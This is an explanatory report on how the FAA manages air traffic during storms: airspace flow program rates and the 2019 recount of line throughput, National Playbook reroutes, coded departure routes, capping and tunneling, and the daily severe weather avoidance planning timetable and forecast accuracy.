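The FAA therefore counted the traffic that had crossed each line in 2019, using the same filters as before. It averaged the three busiest hours of each day, then averaged those figures over the 14 busiest days of the year. It calls the result unconstrained throughput. The FAA's Northeast AFP briefing, which presented the recount to traffic managers and airlines, also gives ranges for the program rate, based on how serious the impact is.

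| Line | Old baseline | Unconstrained throughput | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A08 | 120 | 153 | 122–153 | 92–121 | 91 or lower |
| BW1 | 40 | 49 | 39–49 | 20–38 | 19 or lower |
| DC7 | 95 | 131 | 105–131 | 79–104 | 78 or lower |
| ID1 | 70 | 72 | 58–72 | 43–71 | 42 or lower |
| OB1 | 115 | 149 | 119–149 | 89–118 | 88 or lower |
| OB6 | 100 | 117 | 94–117 | 70–93 | 69 or lower |

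All figures are flights per hour. The FAA's medium and low ranges for ID1 overlap between 58 and 71, which looks like a mistake, since on the other lines the medium range stops just below the low one. For most lines, low impact means at least about 80 percent of the unconstrained throughput and high impact means less than about 60 percent. On BW1, high impact means less than about 40 percent, and the briefing doesn't explain why.

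The FAA explains the effect of the old numbers with an example from A08. Managers expect storms around Cleveland and New York and know many flights will go through Washington Center instead. They agree to run A08 at 95 percent of normal for three hours and then reduce it to 75 percent. With the old baseline of 120, 95 percent comes to 114 flights an hour. But 153 flights can cross the line in a busy hour, so the program lets through only about 75 percent of normal traffic.

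A 95 percent rate would be 145 flights an hour based on the new figure, compared with 114 based on the old baseline of 120. If 95 percent was the right cut and demand was high enough, using the old baseline would have held back 31 more flights an hour than necessary, which the FAA calls over-control. The second step, 75 percent of the old baseline, would have been more severe, allowing only 90 flights an hour. That is about 59 percent of the measured traffic, which is now in the high-impact range.

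The error varied from line to line. The old baseline was two flights too low for ID1 and 36 too low for DC7, so two programs that both ran at 90 percent could have had very different effects on traffic.

The recount also estimated capacity from the busiest quarter-hours. This gave higher rates of 164 an hour for A08 and 96 for ID1, a third more than ID1's hourly figure. The FAA and the centers chose the hourly counts because controllers can cope with an occasional spike but may not be able to sustain that rate.

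Even the hourly figure measures capacity only indirectly. Controllers handled that much traffic on busy days in 2019, but they might have been able to handle more if more flights had come. Three busy hours spread over a day also don't prove that controllers could keep up that pace all afternoon. The baseline also goes out of date when traffic patterns change.

The 2019 figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2007 because the later figures count a smaller part of the traffic. The 2007 filters did not exclude flights by where they took off, but the later ones leave out flights from Boston, New York, Washington and Cleveland Centers, as well as from Europe and Canada. The 2007 guideline for A08 in low-impact weather was 135 to 145 flights an hour, higher than the old baseline of 120 that the FAA replaced. This difference does not by itself show that the FAA had lowered its estimate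 of the airspace's capacity.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Robinson's team looked at whether rates were low enough for severe storms, while the recount measured traffic without restrictions. A manager with a low baseline could hold back too many flights in a mild storm and still let too many through in a severe one.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a storm leaves room for 100 flights an hour for three hours, and more than 100 an hour want to cross. If the rate is 90, 30 crossings go unused and cannot be used later. After three hours, 30 more flights are waiting than there would have been at the right rate. Clearing them takes 18 minutes at 100 an hour, so flights farther back in the queue leave 18 minutes later than they otherwise would.

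If the rate is 110, there are 30 flights too many, and some will be in the air before anyone notices. An aircraft can usually lose only two or three minutes per hour of flight by slowing down, according to the *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit* (2026) from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers. Controllers therefore have to make flights circle or turn them onto longer routes, which adds work in airspace that is already too busy. If managers then lower the rate, the flights they can still hold tend to be those with the shortest distance to fly, so passengers at nearby airports may wait because of an error that let through flights from farther away. On some days in 2007, controllers also held departures from New York so that arrivals could use the departures' airspace.

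Managers find out about over-delivery quickly, because controllers get more flights than they can handle. Over-control is easier to miss, because airspace with fewer flights than it could handle is quiet, and a manager may conclude that the program worked well. Because there is no record of when the FAA adopted the old baselines, there is no simple way to estimate how many flights they delayed.

Over-control first affects airlines and their passengers, who have to wait, while over-delivery first burdens controllers. Airlines therefore have a reason to argue for a higher rate and the centers have a reason to prefer a lower one, even if they agree on the forecast. The FAA responds in the 2020 plan that airlines give up some flexibility in a severe storm but get a more predictable operation in return, with more flights through the airspace overall.

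When an AFP and a ground delay program cover some of the same flights, the FAA's plan also advises against adjusting the rates to give both programs the same average delay. Doing so may seem fair, but it adds delay that neither the airspace nor the airport requires. Each rate should depend on the capacity that the program is supposed to protect.

### Rate setting since the recount

The FAA applied the same counting method to traffic bound for Florida. In its *SE AFP Briefing on Split AFPs* (2021), the agency reminded managers that unconstrained throughput is a starting point for discussion, not a program rate. Baselines can also change quickly. On one Florida line in the briefing, the average for the busiest days rose from 74 flights an hour one year to 99 the next. For inland traffic, the FAA used counts from after a redesign of Florida's routes because they better matched current traffic.

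The briefing proposed dividing the Florida traffic among four smaller lines, each with its own rate. A single rate for a long line can be too low at one end and too high at the other. With separate lines, managers could, for example, cut traffic over the Gulf coast without restricting the Atlantic routes. Specialists had been considering similar smaller programs for the Northeast in 2008.

Even with better baselines, managers still had to judge how much to cut the rate. In its *2022 Focus Five* (2022), a list of the year's priorities, the FAA acknowledged that the Command Center and the centers needed defined thresholds for choosing AFP rates. It planned to set them by reviewing programs after they ended. It also began tracking whether flights in AFPs took off at their assigned times, with a goal of at least 70 percent. Meeting that goal could still leave up to 30 percent of flights off schedule,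 so too many might reach the line in a given hour even when the rate was right.

The FAA published an AFP Guidebook in March 2023. In a notice, *The AFP Guidebook is Available*, it asked airlines and other operators to distribute the book to their staff before the storm season. The FAA's *TFM Training* page lists the guidebook alongside the 2020 plan and the briefing on the recount, but does not list a separate, newer count for the Northeast lines.

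At least one large airline has since argued for earlier decisions. United Airlines' *United SWAP 2025* (2025) includes "Don't wait, make the call" among its proposals for storm days and asks the FAA to extend the Northeast throughput model to the rest of the country. This contrasts with the wait-and-see attitude that the Command Center manager described in 2007. But United did not say what rates it would accept, and an airline that wants a prompt decision can still argue for a higher rate.

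An early decision may also need more revisions. CANSO advises air traffic providers to develop AFPs with airlines, and warns that departure times in a program lasting several hours are likely to change as conditions do. Better forecasts could mean fewer changes. The Command Center is also due to get new flow management software under a contract announced in FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026).

A rate that suits southbound flights may be too high if it leaves controllers little room for northbound ones. FAA's *2025 Efficiency Initiatives One Pager* (2025) lists as one of its priorities studying how the rates and altitude limits of Florida AFPs affect departures, and balancing the rates so that more flights could go north.

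## How do playbook reroutes work?

Instead of holding flights on the ground, the FAA can send them by a different route if every center along it is willing to handle them. The FAA keeps many such routes ready in the National Playbook. Each entry, called a play, covers one recurring situation and gives routes for the flights it affects.

FAA's *Severe Weather and Route Management* (2003), a guide for Command Center staff, traces the playbook to a working group on collaborative routing, which wanted controllers and airlines to share a common picture of what was happening. Storms are the main reason for the playbook, but some plays deal with rocket launches from Florida or winter traffic to Colorado's ski resorts.

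### Why the centers agree in advance

When no play fits, Command Center staff create a route that day. According to the guide, they first ask the forecasters and the centers where the weather will develop, how high it will reach and how long it will last. They then check the flights due to cross the area, because airlines have often filed around the weather already. If a reroute is still necessary, staff discuss it with each affected facility and adjust it until it works for all of them. A center that takes the extra flights may have to space out its own traffic or keep it at lower altitudes to make room.

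With a play, the centers have agreed on the route in advance, including details that are easy to get wrong in a hurry. The FAA's *National Playbook*, the section of its traffic management manual that governs the book, requires every route to consist of published points, airways and procedures. If a route follows an airway, it must show where a flight joins and leaves. If it changes from one airway to another, the two must meet at a charted point, or the route must name the exit from one and the entrance to the other.

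The Command Center must still talk to the affected facilities on the day it uses a play. But the centers already know the route works in normal conditions, so they only have to decide whether they can take the traffic that afternoon.

### Reading a play

Texas to Florida, one of the shorter plays in the FAA's *National Severe Weather Playbook* (2025), is for days when weather affects the Gulf coast. It covers flights from two airports in Houston and two in Dallas to Orlando, Tampa, Sarasota, West Palm Beach, Fort Lauderdale and Miami. It involves the Houston, Fort Worth, Memphis, Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami centers. Managers choose one of its three options according to how much of the system the weather is affecting.

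| Option | From Houston | From Dallas | Joining point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near the coast, past Mobile, Alabama | Over McComb, Mississippi, and Crestview, Florida | DEFUN, in the Florida Panhandle |
| 2 | Inland to MERDN, near Meridian, Mississippi | Over El Dorado, Arkansas, then to MERDN | ACORI or DEEDA, between Montgomery, Alabama, and Florida |
| 3 | North to Memphis, then over Montgomery | Through Oklahoma and across northern Arkansas | ACORI or DEEDA |

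The play gives each route in two parts, one from the departure airport to a joining point and the other from there to the destination. The second part ends with an arrival procedure, a published path into the airport, so the flights are back on a standard route by the time they approach Florida's airports.

To build a route from Dallas-Fort Worth to Miami under option 2, a dispatcher joins the Dallas line that ends at ACORI to the Miami line that starts there. The flight goes over El Dorado to MERDN, follows airway Q184 to ARNNY, continues to ACORI and then takes the FROGZ4 arrival into Miami. Because lines combine this way, the play needs only 23 of them to give 72 complete routes, one for each pair of airports under each option.

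Option 3 stays farthest from the coast. It makes a flight from Dallas to Miami roughly 250 nautical miles, or about a quarter, longer than the direct path, measured along straight lines between the route's named points.

### From request to expiry

Suppose storms are spreading along the coast of Louisiana and Mississippi. Traffic managers at Houston Center can ask for the Texas to Florida play, or the Command Center can propose it. The play becomes active only after the Command Center has coordinated with all six centers. The Command Center issues a numbered advisory to airlines and air traffic facilities and also tells the centers by voice.

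FAA's *Route Advisories* requires the message to name the area to avoid, the reason, the flights and facilities included, and the hours when the route applies. The message also rates the chance of an extension as high, medium, low or none, which helps an airline decide what to do with a flight due to leave near the end of the period. It also lists any miles-in-trail restrictions and any changes to the printed play.

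If a flight is at least 45 minutes from departure, its operator should then file the new route. If it is closer to departure, the center responsible for the departure airport makes sure the flight has the right route. If the flight is already in the air, the center controlling it does this.

The centers' computers can alter routes automatically to fit local arrangements, which could undo part of a reroute. Controllers therefore mark the part of the route that has to stay the same, which prevents the computers from changing it. A pair of chevrons on the controller's screen shows where the protected part begins and ends.

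The Command Center can adjust a play while it is running, as long as it tells all the affected facilities and puts the change in the advisory. Some plays list likely changes. For example, the WATRS play, which uses routes over the Atlantic, excludes LaGuardia arrivals by default but lists a route for them that managers can add if New York's approach controllers and the Boston and New York centers agree.

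While the play is active, the centers report on its effects and whether they still need it. The play ends at the time in the advisory unless the Command Center extends it or cancels it early. Flights that have already received the new route normally stay on it after a cancellation, so canceling early mainly helps flights that have not yet changed their plans.

### Required and recommended routes

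The heading of an advisory shows whether operators have to act. They must respond to a required route but only have to consider a recommended one. An advisory may also be marked as planned, meaning that measures might follow, or as information only.

Operators have the right to refuse a required route and wait on the ground, divert to another airport or ask to keep the route they filed. They can't fly the filed route without approval. If the flight hasn't left, the request goes to a specialist at the Command Center, who consults the facilities involved and answers the operator.

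During an AFP, a route-out is meant to let an airline choose whether a flight waits for the direct route or leaves sooner on a longer one. A required detour would remove that choice, so the Command Center issues route-outs as recommended routes or ties them to the flow constrained area, according to the FAA's 2020 plan for the Northeast.

An advisory can also invite operators to choose their own path around the weather. In that case, it has to include at least one other route as a default.

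### Keeping the book up to date

The FAA reissues the Playbook every 56 days, on the same schedule as its aviation charts. The FAA's *National Severe Weather Playbook* (2008) listed 162 plays, and the number has more than doubled since. The table compares the 2008 edition with those from 2009, 2016 and 2025.

| Edition | Plays listed | New | Deleted | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 162 | 3 | 0 | 26 |
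| May 2009 | 175 | 8 | 0 | 65 |
| September 2016 | 279 | 1 | 0 | 122 |
| June 2025 | 379 | 6 | 1 | 198 |

The printed total includes deleted plays, so the June 2025 edition had 378 plays that managers could use. More than half of them had changed since the previous edition.

Many of the changes only updated names. An arrival procedure's name ends in a number that changes when the FAA revises the procedure, and every play that uses the procedure then needs the new name. In June 2025, Denver's AALLE3 arrival became AALLE4, which alone affected 31 plays, 26 of them for westbound flights through Canada.

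The Command Center can make such a change throughout the book at once, so modifying 198 plays did not require 198 negotiations. New paths take more work because the affected centers have to agree on them. The July 2008 edition had far fewer modifications, but most of them added or changed actual routes, many for flights from Houston Center's territory. The number of modified plays is therefore a poor measure of how much work an edition took.

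Three of the six new plays in June 2025 were for Orlando. One gives routes for flights that can't use the GRNCH arrival, and another is for flights that can use neither GRNCH nor PRICY. Different combinations of closed routes may need separate plays, which probably helps explain why the playbook has grown.

Centers must propose changes at least 60 days before an edition comes out. The FAA's navigation data staff must report renamed points and procedures at least 45 days before the new charts. The June 2025 edition lists a later deadline for modifications, one week before the next edition, but this may be for final corrections. The Command Center reviews the whole book once a year. The FAA published an edition that took effect on 9 July 2026.

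### Coded departure routes

Plays work well for arrivals and for flights crossing the country, but the FAA's 2003 guide says departures usually need more flexibility. If a storm blocks the southern path out of an airport, managers may want to send some of the waiting flights west without rerouting the rest. For this they use coded departure routes, each a complete alternative route from one airport to another.

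As with a play, all affected facilities have to approve a coded route before it goes into the database. The route also has to connect with the normal arrival routes at the destination. Under FAA's *Coded Departure Routes*, each route has an eight-character code, with three letters for the departure airport, three for the destination and two characters that the center chooses. For example, a code beginning with ORDMIA is for a flight from Chicago O'Hare to Miami.

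If the airline has an agreement with the FAA, a controller can use a shortened clearance instead of reading out every point on the new route. This saves the most time when a line of aircraft is waiting to leave and each one needs a change. General aviation pilots have been able to use coded departure routes (CDRs) since 2007, according to Flying's *Coded Departure Routes*. They write "CDR capable" in their flight plans. As *Coded Departure Route (CDR)* explains, this tells controllers that the pilot has a current list of the routes on board, the right navigation equipment and enough fuel to accept a new route.

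A coded route moves flights from a blocked departure path to an open one. The 2003 guide suggests, for example, that when storms affect the way south out of Chicago, flights to Texas can leave to the west over Moline, Illinois. The detour can be short. At Denver, all the coded routes rejoined the usual routes before leaving Denver Center's airspace. But the aircraft has to carry fuel for the longer route before the pilot knows whether that route will be needed, and carrying the extra weight burns some fuel.

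The FAA updates coded routes on the same 56-day cycle and closes the database to changes 35 days before each new version to check for errors. If a center can't fix an error immediately, the affected route is left out until a later version.

### Routes over the ocean and through Canada

Coded departure routes may take a flight only a short distance off its usual path, while route-outs over the ocean or through Canada can keep it out of a whole region. A common choice on the East Coast is AZEZU, a route through the oceanic airspace that New York Center controls. Flights between the Northeast and Florida can take it to avoid the overland routes through Washington Center.

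Ocean routes add distance, and only aircraft equipped to fly over water can use them. Room to steer around storms is also limited, because the military uses large areas off the coast. The 2003 guide describes some of the routes as corridors between these areas, where controllers could not let a flight turn aside by 20 miles or more. Several plays in the 2025 edition go through military airspace off Virginia, and managers can use them only if all five areas of that airspace are available.

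Routes through Canada take flights out of Cleveland Center, which handles much of the traffic between the Midwest and the Northeast. Eastbound routes let flights from the west reach New York and Boston while leaving more room in Cleveland's airspace for departures. Westbound routes help clear the lines of aircraft waiting to take off in the Northeast and give pilots who stay on the usual routes more space to steer around storms.

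Eight of the westbound plays are named after Sault Ste. Marie, on the Michigan-Ontario border. Flying from New York to Los Angeles via that point adds about 140 nautical miles, or between 6 and 7 percent, to the direct distance. A large long-range jet can usually fly the extra distance, but the FAA warns that smaller aircraft may have trouble carrying enough fuel for the Canadian routes.

The Command Center also has to publish the eastbound routes five to six hours before the storms are due, or flights from the West Coast will leave too soon to use them. NAV CANADA, which runs Canada's air traffic control, has to approve the routes first. According to the 2003 guide, the Toronto and Montreal centers also have to consult their own controllers before accepting extra traffic, so managers should allow more time than for a reroute within the United States.

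When Toronto Center cannot accept traffic, a play called Lake Erie West sends westbound flights from New York State and New England along the American side of the border instead of through Canada.

### Keeping flights low

Managers can also relieve crowded airspace by keeping some flights lower, without moving them very far to either side. Long-distance flights fill the high-altitude sectors, while the sectors below often have room. Capping keeps departing flights in the lower sectors longer than usual, and tunneling brings arriving flights down into them early.

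In one example of tunneling from the FAA's Northeast plan, Washington Center often asks Jacksonville Center to send it flights for Washington and Baltimore at 23,000 feet or below. This keeps those flights out of Washington Center's high-altitude sectors and leaves more room there for traffic going farther north. The plan says this can sometimes remove the need for an AFP. Capping helps in a similar way when departures and long-distance flights are competing for the same sectors. If the departures stay low, managers don't have to stop them to let the other flights through.

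Some plays, known as low-level escape routes, combine a low altitude with a fixed path. One of them, Limbo North, covers flights from Washington, Baltimore and several airports in Virginia and North Carolina to Philadelphia and New York. All the flights stay at 7,000 feet for the whole route. During a planning call, air traffic managers in the Washington area ask airlines to volunteer flights. Crews must not ask to climb, and controllers must not let them, because a flight that climbed into the sectors above would add to the traffic the play is supposed to reduce.

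The main drawback is higher fuel use, because jets burn more fuel per mile in the denser air at low altitudes. An escape play for Orlando, for example, keeps many northbound flights at 22,000 feet until they are well on their way to Montgomery, and includes an instruction for crews to load fuel for this. Flights to Atlanta and Charlotte stay at that altitude all the way.

A play called WEVEL keeps flights from the Washington area at 22,000 feet or below and sends them north through western New York State. One of its routes to Kennedy Airport passes through Ithaca, Albany and Providence, and straight lines between those places add up to more than three times the direct distance from Washington to New York. A shorter alternative down the Hudson Valley is still more than twice the direct distance. An airline would have little reason to accept either route unless the usual paths were closed or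 the wait for them was very long.

The FAA sets the floor of its Northeast AFPs at 12,000 feet and normally refuses to raise it, partly because managers need the airspace up to 23,000 feet for escape routes, capping and tunneling. If the floor were higher, flights trying to avoid an AFP could go underneath it and fill that airspace.

### When fixed routes help little

A fixed route is useful only if it stays open until the flights reach the storm area. The wait is longest for plays that reroute cross-country flights. The 2003 guide says managers at Chicago Center's end of the system have to start these reroutes several hours before the traffic reaches the Midwest. Starting that early can work when a long line of storms is moving steadily in one direction, because forecasters have a reasonable chance of predicting which side will be clear.

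Scattered storms in a warm, humid air mass are harder to plan around. They grow and fade in different places during an afternoon, so by the time a flight from California arrives, its new route may be blocked and the old one open. The FAA's Northeast plan describes fixed routes as "of little help" in these conditions.

Instead of rerouting flights, controllers can increase the spacing between them and let pilots steer around individual storms. The 2003 guide suggests considering this before a reroute. It lets pilots use gaps between storms that no one could have predicted when the routes were published, but each turn takes some of the controller's time.

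Fixed routes also tend to concentrate flights. In 2003, the plays for eastbound flights across the country typically merged into one route within Denver Center, which often had to ask upstream centers to space the flights out. A new storm on a shared route like that could delay all the flights that managers had sent there.

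## How is a storm day planned?

On a storm day, managers usually need several tools at once, and each one affects the others. The severe weather avoidance plan (SWAP) sets out which tools the FAA will use, where and from what time. Managers have to settle much of it in the morning, although storms in the Northeast usually form in the afternoon.

### Who writes the plan

Under FAA's *Severe Weather Avoidance Plan (SWAP)*, part of the agency's manual for traffic managers, a center that expects storms can write a SWAP statement. The statement lists the routes and airspace the center expects to lose, the hours affected and the possible responses, such as coded departure routes, plays, capping or an AFP. The center sends it to the Command Center, which discusses it with the other facilities and may issue a SWAP advisory so that airlines and controllers know which initiatives to expect. The Command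 Center makes the final decision on traffic flows and reroutes.

The National Weather Service stations meteorologists at the centers. Squires and Struckmann (2009), who both worked at New York Center, describe the routine there in *Verification of Severe Weather Avoidance Plan (SWAP) Forecasts for the New York*. By 11 a.m. each day from mid-April to the end of September, the center's forecaster handed the traffic management supervisor a short statement. Its first sentence gave the chance that the center would have to implement SWAP, which means regulating departures and directing them to whatever routes are open. The rest described where and when storms would form, how tall they would grow and which routes they would affect. The supervisor sent the statement to the Command Center, where staff added alternative routes and issued the advisory.

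The forecaster needed to know the airspace as well as the weather. A storm 30,000 feet tall over the western part of New York Center's territory has little effect, because flights from New York have usually climbed above 30,000 feet before they reach it. The same storm near the city can block flights that are still climbing. The statement also affected staffing, since the center generally refused controllers' requests for leave if it might need SWAP the next day.

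### Which measures come first

The manual lists six measures for the Command Center to use, as far as possible, in this order: wider miles-in-trail spacing, SWAP advisories, reroutes, ground delay programs, AFPs and ground stops. The order runs roughly from least to most disruptive. It makes more sense as a ranking of what to prefer when drawing up the plan, because managers can't wait for each measure to fail before trying the next. They can widen the spacing between flights at short notice, but an AFP needs hours of warning to catch flights from distant cities.

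Facilities must also "favor and accept" traffic that does not normally come through their area, and tell the Command Center when a route becomes unusable and when it can take normal traffic again. If a storm has reduced a route's capacity but not eliminated it, the manual calls for spacing restrictions to keep the route open. When pilots turn well away from a route or decline to fly it, the facility must record at least two of the flights, which gives the Command Center some evidence for the closure.

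A center may not have room for traffic it has a duty to accept. On 27 July 2017, the Command Center asked Cleveland Center about moving flights from one airway to another. Cleveland passed the question to Indianapolis Center, which refused because it had storms on the second airway. Observers from Lincoln Laboratory recorded the exchange, which appears in *CoSPA and Traffic Flow Impact Operational Demonstration for the 2017 Convective Season* (Venuti, Klingle-Wilson and colleagues, 2018).

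### The timetable

Planning starts the day before. A Command Center team compares the forecast with past days of similar weather, publishes a draft plan and discusses it online with the centers and airlines. According to the FAA's Northeast AFP briefing, the final version may rate the chance of an AFP as low, medium or high. Planners should show the expected traffic hour by hour and list anything else that could reduce capacity, such as a rocket launch or runway work, according to the FAA's *2023 East-North SWAP Briefing*. They can issue some route advisories the day before, and airlines can plan fuel for longer routes.

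The table combines the steps in the 2023 briefing with those in the FAA's 2020 plan for the Northeast. Times are Eastern.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 to 8 a.m. | The first planning session confirms or changes the previous day's plan |
| 7:30 a.m. | FAA managers in the region hold an internal call |
| 9 to 11 a.m. | The Command Center issues AFPs and any ground delay programs, unless it has deferred the decision |
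| 10:15 a.m. | New York Center briefs airline dispatchers on likely closures and second and third choices of route |
| 11 a.m. | FAA facilities go through a checklist, and each agrees to the measures or proposes alternatives |
| 11:15 a.m. | A planning session goes over the results |
| By 1 p.m. | Measures for LaGuardia begin, along with plays and low-altitude routes |
| By 2 p.m. | Washington Center begins capping and tunneling |

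The Command Center publishes a revised plan every two hours. The measures at the bottom of the table can wait until the afternoon because they mostly affect flights close to the storms. An AFP has to come earlier because some of the flights it holds depart from the other side of the country.

The FAA puts the critical decision window for AFPs at five to six hours before the storms. It also sets a deadline of 15:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which in summer is 11 a.m. in New York and 8 a.m. in Los Angeles. A flight that leaves Los Angeles at 8 a.m. and takes four hours to reach an AFP line in Cleveland Center crosses it at 3 p.m. Eastern, when storms may be blocking much of the airspace. If the Command Center doesn't issue the AFP until noon, the flight is already in the air and so is exempt.

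Planners also need to forecast when a storm will end. Venuti and colleagues calculated that most flights last one to two hours and that airlines need another hour and a half to two hours to plan them. Holding these flights at their origin therefore requires a forecast 2.5 to 4 hours ahead. The storm may then restrict the airspace for two to four hours, so a forecast that includes its end has to reach 4.5 to 8 hours ahead. To cut arrivals by half, managers also have to hold some flights that last more than four hours.

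### 19 June 2017

The observers' notes from 19 June 2017 show how the timetable works when the forecast is good. A cold front lay along the East Coast, and successive forecasts that morning showed a line of storms reducing traffic by 1 to 3 p.m. Eastern. Command Center staff were considering AFPs before the first planning session.

The FAA declared SWAP at 8:50 a.m. A supervisor at New York's approach control facility thought this was too early and that the planned arrival rate for Kennedy was too low. At the Command Center, an experimental forecasting tool showed airspace in eastern Pennsylvania and New York State losing more than half its capacity between 1:30 and 5:30 p.m. The planner knew that the tool often underestimated severe storms. By 9:30 the planner and other staff had decided on two AFPs beginning at 1 p.m., OB1 for traffic through Cleveland Center and A08 for traffic through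 Washington Center.

At 1:20 p.m. staff checked the forecast again for changes in the storms' timing or strength. Around 4:40 an intense storm was over Newark, and managers in New York wanted to know whether more would follow. The forecast showed several more hours of storms in central Pennsylvania and New York State. By 7 p.m. a supervisor was canceling departure stops and expected two of the blocked exits from New York's airspace to reopen soon.

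Reopening a route also takes planning. In the 2023 briefing, the FAA recommends using the forecast to choose a pathfinder, a flight that tries a closed route before others follow. The pathfinder may be a flight already in the air or one that can leave quickly from a nearby airport such as Teterboro.

The decision on 19 June came three and a half hours before the programs started and about four hours before the expected loss of capacity. This was more notice than the two hours managers gave on average for the A05 line in 2007, but less than the FAA's window of five to six hours. Lead time averaged 3.4 hours across five AFP lines between March and September 2017.

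Total daily delay is a poor measure of whether a plan worked. *National Airspace System Performance Review* (Hanson, 2023) reports almost the same national delay on two storm days that summer, 72,857 minutes on 28 July and 71,391 on 7 August. Weather caused more than 90 percent of the delay on both days. But the New York facilities handled 92 percent of scheduled arrivals on the first day and only 83 percent on the second. A canceled flight adds nothing to the delay total, so a day with many cancellations can look better than it was.

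### Three patterns of storm

The FAA's 2020 plan groups severe storm days in the Northeast into three scenarios, based on which centers lose capacity. Planners then choose measures according to whether the storms will reach a critical area early or late in the day.

| Where the storms are | Critical area | Storms won't reach it by early evening | Storms will reach it by early afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
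| Mostly Cleveland Center | Eastern Pennsylvania and the New York airports | AFPs on OB1 and A08; on OB6, ID1 and DC7; or on BW1 | Ground stops or ground delay programs for Newark, Kennedy, LaGuardia and Philadelphia; timed reroutes, including through Canada |
| Mostly Washington Center | Northern Virginia and the border with Indianapolis Center | AFPs on OB1 and A08, or on OB6, ID1 and DC7 | The same programs for the four airports; timed reroutes, possibly through Canada |
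| Cleveland, Washington and New York Centers | Eastern Pennsylvania, northern Virginia and the border with Indianapolis Center | AFPs on OB1 and A08, or on OB6, ID1 and DC7 | The same airport programs and reroutes, plus AFPs to reduce traffic into the Northeast |

When storms mainly affect Cleveland or Washington Center, the other takes the overflow, and managers try to keep using whatever capacity the affected center has left. When storms affect all three centers, no neighbor has enough room, so managers cut traffic in every direction and reroute fewer flights.

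When storms arrive early, managers switch to airport programs, probably because they need to limit arrivals at each airport, which an AFP can't do. The scenarios depend heavily on timing, so if storms expected in the evening arrive at 2 p.m., managers may have chosen the wrong set of programs.

### Deciding before the forecast is reliable

The main forecast for planners is a map of expected storms. According to the Aviation Weather Center's *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Forecast help*, it comes out every two hours and covers four, six and eight hours ahead. Until 2014 the equivalent maps covered two, four and six hours. Eckert (2021), of the Weather Service, notes that the final version no longer shows areas where forecasters have low confidence. That makes the map simpler, but a blank area can mean either that forecasters expect no storms or that they aren't sure.

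Squires and Struckmann checked New York Center's SWAP forecasts for the 2008 season. The forecasters issued 161 statements, each in one of four categories, and the center implemented SWAP on 57 of the days they covered.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Days | SWAP implemented | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not expected | 0% | 65 | 1 | 2% |
| Possible | Under 50% | 55 | 19 | 35% |
| Probable | 50% to under 95% | 21 | 18 | 86% |
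| Expected | 95% or more | 20 | 19 | 95% |

Forecasters gave a definite forecast, either "expected" or "not expected", on 85 days, and only two of those forecasts were wrong. On one of those two days, Tropical Storm Hanna did arrive, but so few aircraft were flying that the center didn't need SWAP.

The results are less reassuring for a planner who has to decide in the morning. On 37 of the 57 SWAP days, about two-thirds, the forecast had been only "possible" or "probable." How often SWAP followed a "possible" forecast also varied during the season. It did so after 8 of 13 such forecasts in June but only 1 of 13 in August.

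The check was also easier than the AFP decision. The forecasters had until 11 a.m., the deadline for dealing with West Coast flights, and they had to predict only whether the center would implement SWAP. A planner choosing an AFP also needs to know where and when the storms will occur. The score may be somewhat inflated because the managers who decided whether to implement SWAP had read the forecast.

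Errors in a storm's forecast location matter most near the airports. In *Estimation of New York Departure Fix Capacities in Fair and Convective Weather*, Underhill and DeLaura counted departures on 74 days in 2011 over the departure fixes, the points where flights leave New York's local airspace. When the forecast showed a route blocked within the local airspace, no flights used the fix in about 65 percent of half-hour periods. When the blockage was much farther along the route, traffic was almost as heavy as in moderate weather. A forecast that is right about a storm's size can therefore still lead to a bad plan if the storm is a short distance from where planners expected it.

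In 2017, storms repeatedly formed earlier, were more intense and grew taller than Lincoln Laboratory's eight-hour forecast predicted. The forecast was better at predicting large weather systems than scattered storms. For 5 p.m. on 19 June, it correctly placed a line of storms over New York. On 14 July, however, it missed the start of a small cluster in New York Center's airspace. The cluster was not very intense, but it stayed there and badly disrupted arrivals and departures.

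Forecasts can also agree and still be wrong. Lincoln Laboratory's tool for estimating usable airspace combined several weather models and reported high confidence when their results were close together. On 15 June 2017 it reported high confidence, but storms over eastern Cleveland Center grew very quickly and blocked much more airspace than it had predicted. Only one model had come close to the actual loss, and even that one did not predict such fast growth.

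Forecast models have changed since 2017, so the errors of that year may not be typical now. *CDM Recap of Activities '23* (Payne, 2023) lists new assessments of the planners' map and the Lincoln Laboratory forecast among the tasks the FAA and airlines had set. The Aviation Weather Center's *TCF Eval Summer 2025* (2025) announced another evaluation for August 2025, ahead of a change of weather models scheduled for February 2026. That change would significantly affect how forecasters made the map.

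Even a correct general forecast may not lead to early action. *Impact-Based Decision Support Services for the National Airspace System* (Struckmann, Eckert and Bieger, 2018) describes 3 July 2018, when a single isolated storm disrupted Newark. Forecasters had warned the FAA and airlines about thunderstorms the day before, and the forecast map issued at 7 a.m. showed medium thunderstorm coverage eight hours ahead. The FAA started a ground delay program at noon, but because of heavy traffic, not thunderstorms. The storm formed near Newark at 12:35 p.m., flights were circling by 1:30, and diversions began at 1:45. The FAA did not issue a ground stop for thunderstorms until 4 p.m. In total, 79 flights diverted, at a cost of about $632,000 based on an airline association's estimate of $8,000 per diversion.

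### New York's change in 2013

Five years earlier, the FAA had tried to make such late responses less common. According to NBAA (2013), the agency had often taken a "wait and see" approach to storms in the Northeast. On about 20 days a season in 2011 and 2012, storms around New York then caused many diversions and forced many departing aircraft to taxi back from the runway.

More flights had been landing at LaGuardia, Kennedy and Newark than taking off. When storms blocked the arrival routes, arriving flights turned onto the departure routes. Departures stopped while aircraft kept landing, and the taxiways filled up.

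In late 2012 the FAA and the industry formed the New York Action Team to plan for storm days. From the 2013 season, the FAA graded these days from Level 1 to Level 3, the worst. It aimed to identify Level 3 days a day ahead and to start AFPs, ground delay programs and reroutes early. The FAA also planned to put a New York coordinator in the Command Center on those days and to make some escape routes compulsory.

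The boldest proposal was to cut arrivals at the three main airports for two hours, possibly to between 15 and 22 an hour at each. By comparison, managers discussed rates of 30 to 42 for scattered storms in August 2017. The team expected the cut to keep 100 to 130 arriving flights out of the system, which would leave room for departures and reduce circling and diversions. It also hoped that more flights would operate by the end of the day, despite the cut. A simple count of diversions before and after 2013 could not confirm these expected benefits, because the number of bad storm days varies from year to year.

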